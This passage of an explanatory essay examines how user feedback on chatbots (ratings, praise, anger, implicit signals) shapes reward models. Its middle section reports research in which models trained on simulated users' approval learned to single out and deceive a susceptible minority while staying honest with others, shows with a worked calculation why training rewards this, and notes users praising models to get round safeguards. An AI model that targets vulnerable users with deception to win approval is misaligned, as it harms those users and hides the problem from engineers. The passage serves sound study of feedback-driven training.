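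These experiments used small models and chats from 2023 and 2024, so they can't show what a major lab could achieve with its own logs. *WildReward* continues the work by filtering users' reactions before training a reward model on them. The filtering is necessary partly because some reactions are misleading even when the software classifies them correctly.

### Anger, praise and attempts to steer

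One person Sharma and colleagues interviewed said he usually yells at the chatbot three or four times before starting a new chat. His anger doesn't make the feedback false, because people mostly get angry at bad answers. In the *BlenderBot 3* study, paid reviewers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes but only 70% of their likes. Furious messages are also rare. In Cider Chat, about 0.2% of messages were extremely negative, and 0.03% were extremely positive.

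The more serious problem is feedback that punishes good behaviour or rewards bad behaviour. *WildReward* describes users who reacted negatively when a model rightly refused a sensitive request. Liu and colleagues found users who praised a model for complying with a request it should have refused. Messages whose answers users praised were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen ones.

In chats from a site where people compare chatbots, Liu and colleagues found that some of this praise came from users trying to get round a model's safeguards, who praised it to encourage more harmful replies. These users had correctly noticed that what they say early in a conversation affects what the model does next, which requires no false belief about learning. If a company then trained on their praise as if it were sincere, the mistake would be the company's.

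Refusals made up less than 3% of the replies in the samples Liu and colleagues checked, so unfair reactions to refusals are a small part of all feedback. These reactions could still do disproportionate harm, because they concern the requests that are most important for a model to keep refusing.

A company could try to avoid these problems by watching what users do instead of what they say. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tested signals such as whether a person replied and how long the conversation went on. Training on several of these signals produced chatbots whose messages human judges liked better. But training for replies or longer chats also tended to make the chatbot more controversial or unfriendly, possibly because provoking people makes them answer. Combining length with signs of joy instead cut controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

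### Training on the approval of susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users in everyday settings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned approval. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and mislead them while behaving properly with everyone else.

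A small calculation with invented numbers shows why 2% can be enough. Suppose that an honest reply has a 60% chance of a thumbs up from anybody. A misleading reply has a 90% chance from susceptible users and 10% from the rest. A model that misled everyone would get a thumbs up only 11.6% of the time, so training would soon discourage it. A model that misled only the susceptible users would get

$$0.02\times 0.90+0.98\times 0.60=0.606$$

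or 60.6%, slightly more than the 60% it would get by being honest with everyone. Training favours the higher figure. An engineer who looked at the average would see an improvement of 0.6 percentage points and have no reason to worry.

Correct beliefs about training would not prevent this. The simulated users' approval was enough to cause it, regardless of what a real person might have thought the button did. A user who knew that ratings shape the model for everyone might judge replies more carefully, but a user the chatbot has misled doesn't know there is anything to mark down.

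A milder version of the problem later appeared among real users after the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but OpenAI does not describe the model in its accounts as singling out susceptible people to flatter. The simulations are therefore good evidence that training on approval can produce targeted deception, but they do not establish how often it would happen in a real product, where ratings are only one of several rewards.

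### What a thumb cannot express

Most of the documented damage to feedback would probably remain if every user understood exactly how chatbots learn. A thumbs up or down combines accuracy, tone, length and usefulness in one rating, so a user who gets a correct but rude answer has to choose which quality to rate. Users will probably press thumbs up on a wrong but convincing answer, and they may be unable to change the rating when they discover the mistake. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that ChatGPT did not let users change feedback after sending it. They also point out that the buttons collect individual verdicts on single replies and give users no way to discuss what a chatbot should be for. Social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed reasons for writing a comment.

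A text box solves only part of this, because people find it hard to say what is wrong. Several of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed knew what they wanted but couldn't put it into words the model could interpret, and one especially struggled to describe where things should go in a chart. They often resorted to vague instructions such as "Improve the flow".

False beliefs affect feedback more clearly when users don't know they can give it, as with the 27 people who were unaware of ChatGPT's feedback buttons. The evidence that people withhold ratings because they misunderstand how chatbots learn is limited to one survey answer and a few remarks. A company could measure this effect quite cheaply by showing some users a sentence about what happens to a rating, then comparing them with other users on how often they rate, how many of their ratings are negative, and how well the ratings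 agree with expert judgements.

Changing the interface has already improved feedback in a small study. Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, a chatbot that lets users highlight and comment on parts of a reply, compare versions side by side, and get help turning a vague complaint into a specific one. Twenty people did one writing task with it and another with ChatGPT. They gave more and higher-quality feedback with FeedbackGPT, although its added features were meant to help them express complaints, not to explain how models learn.
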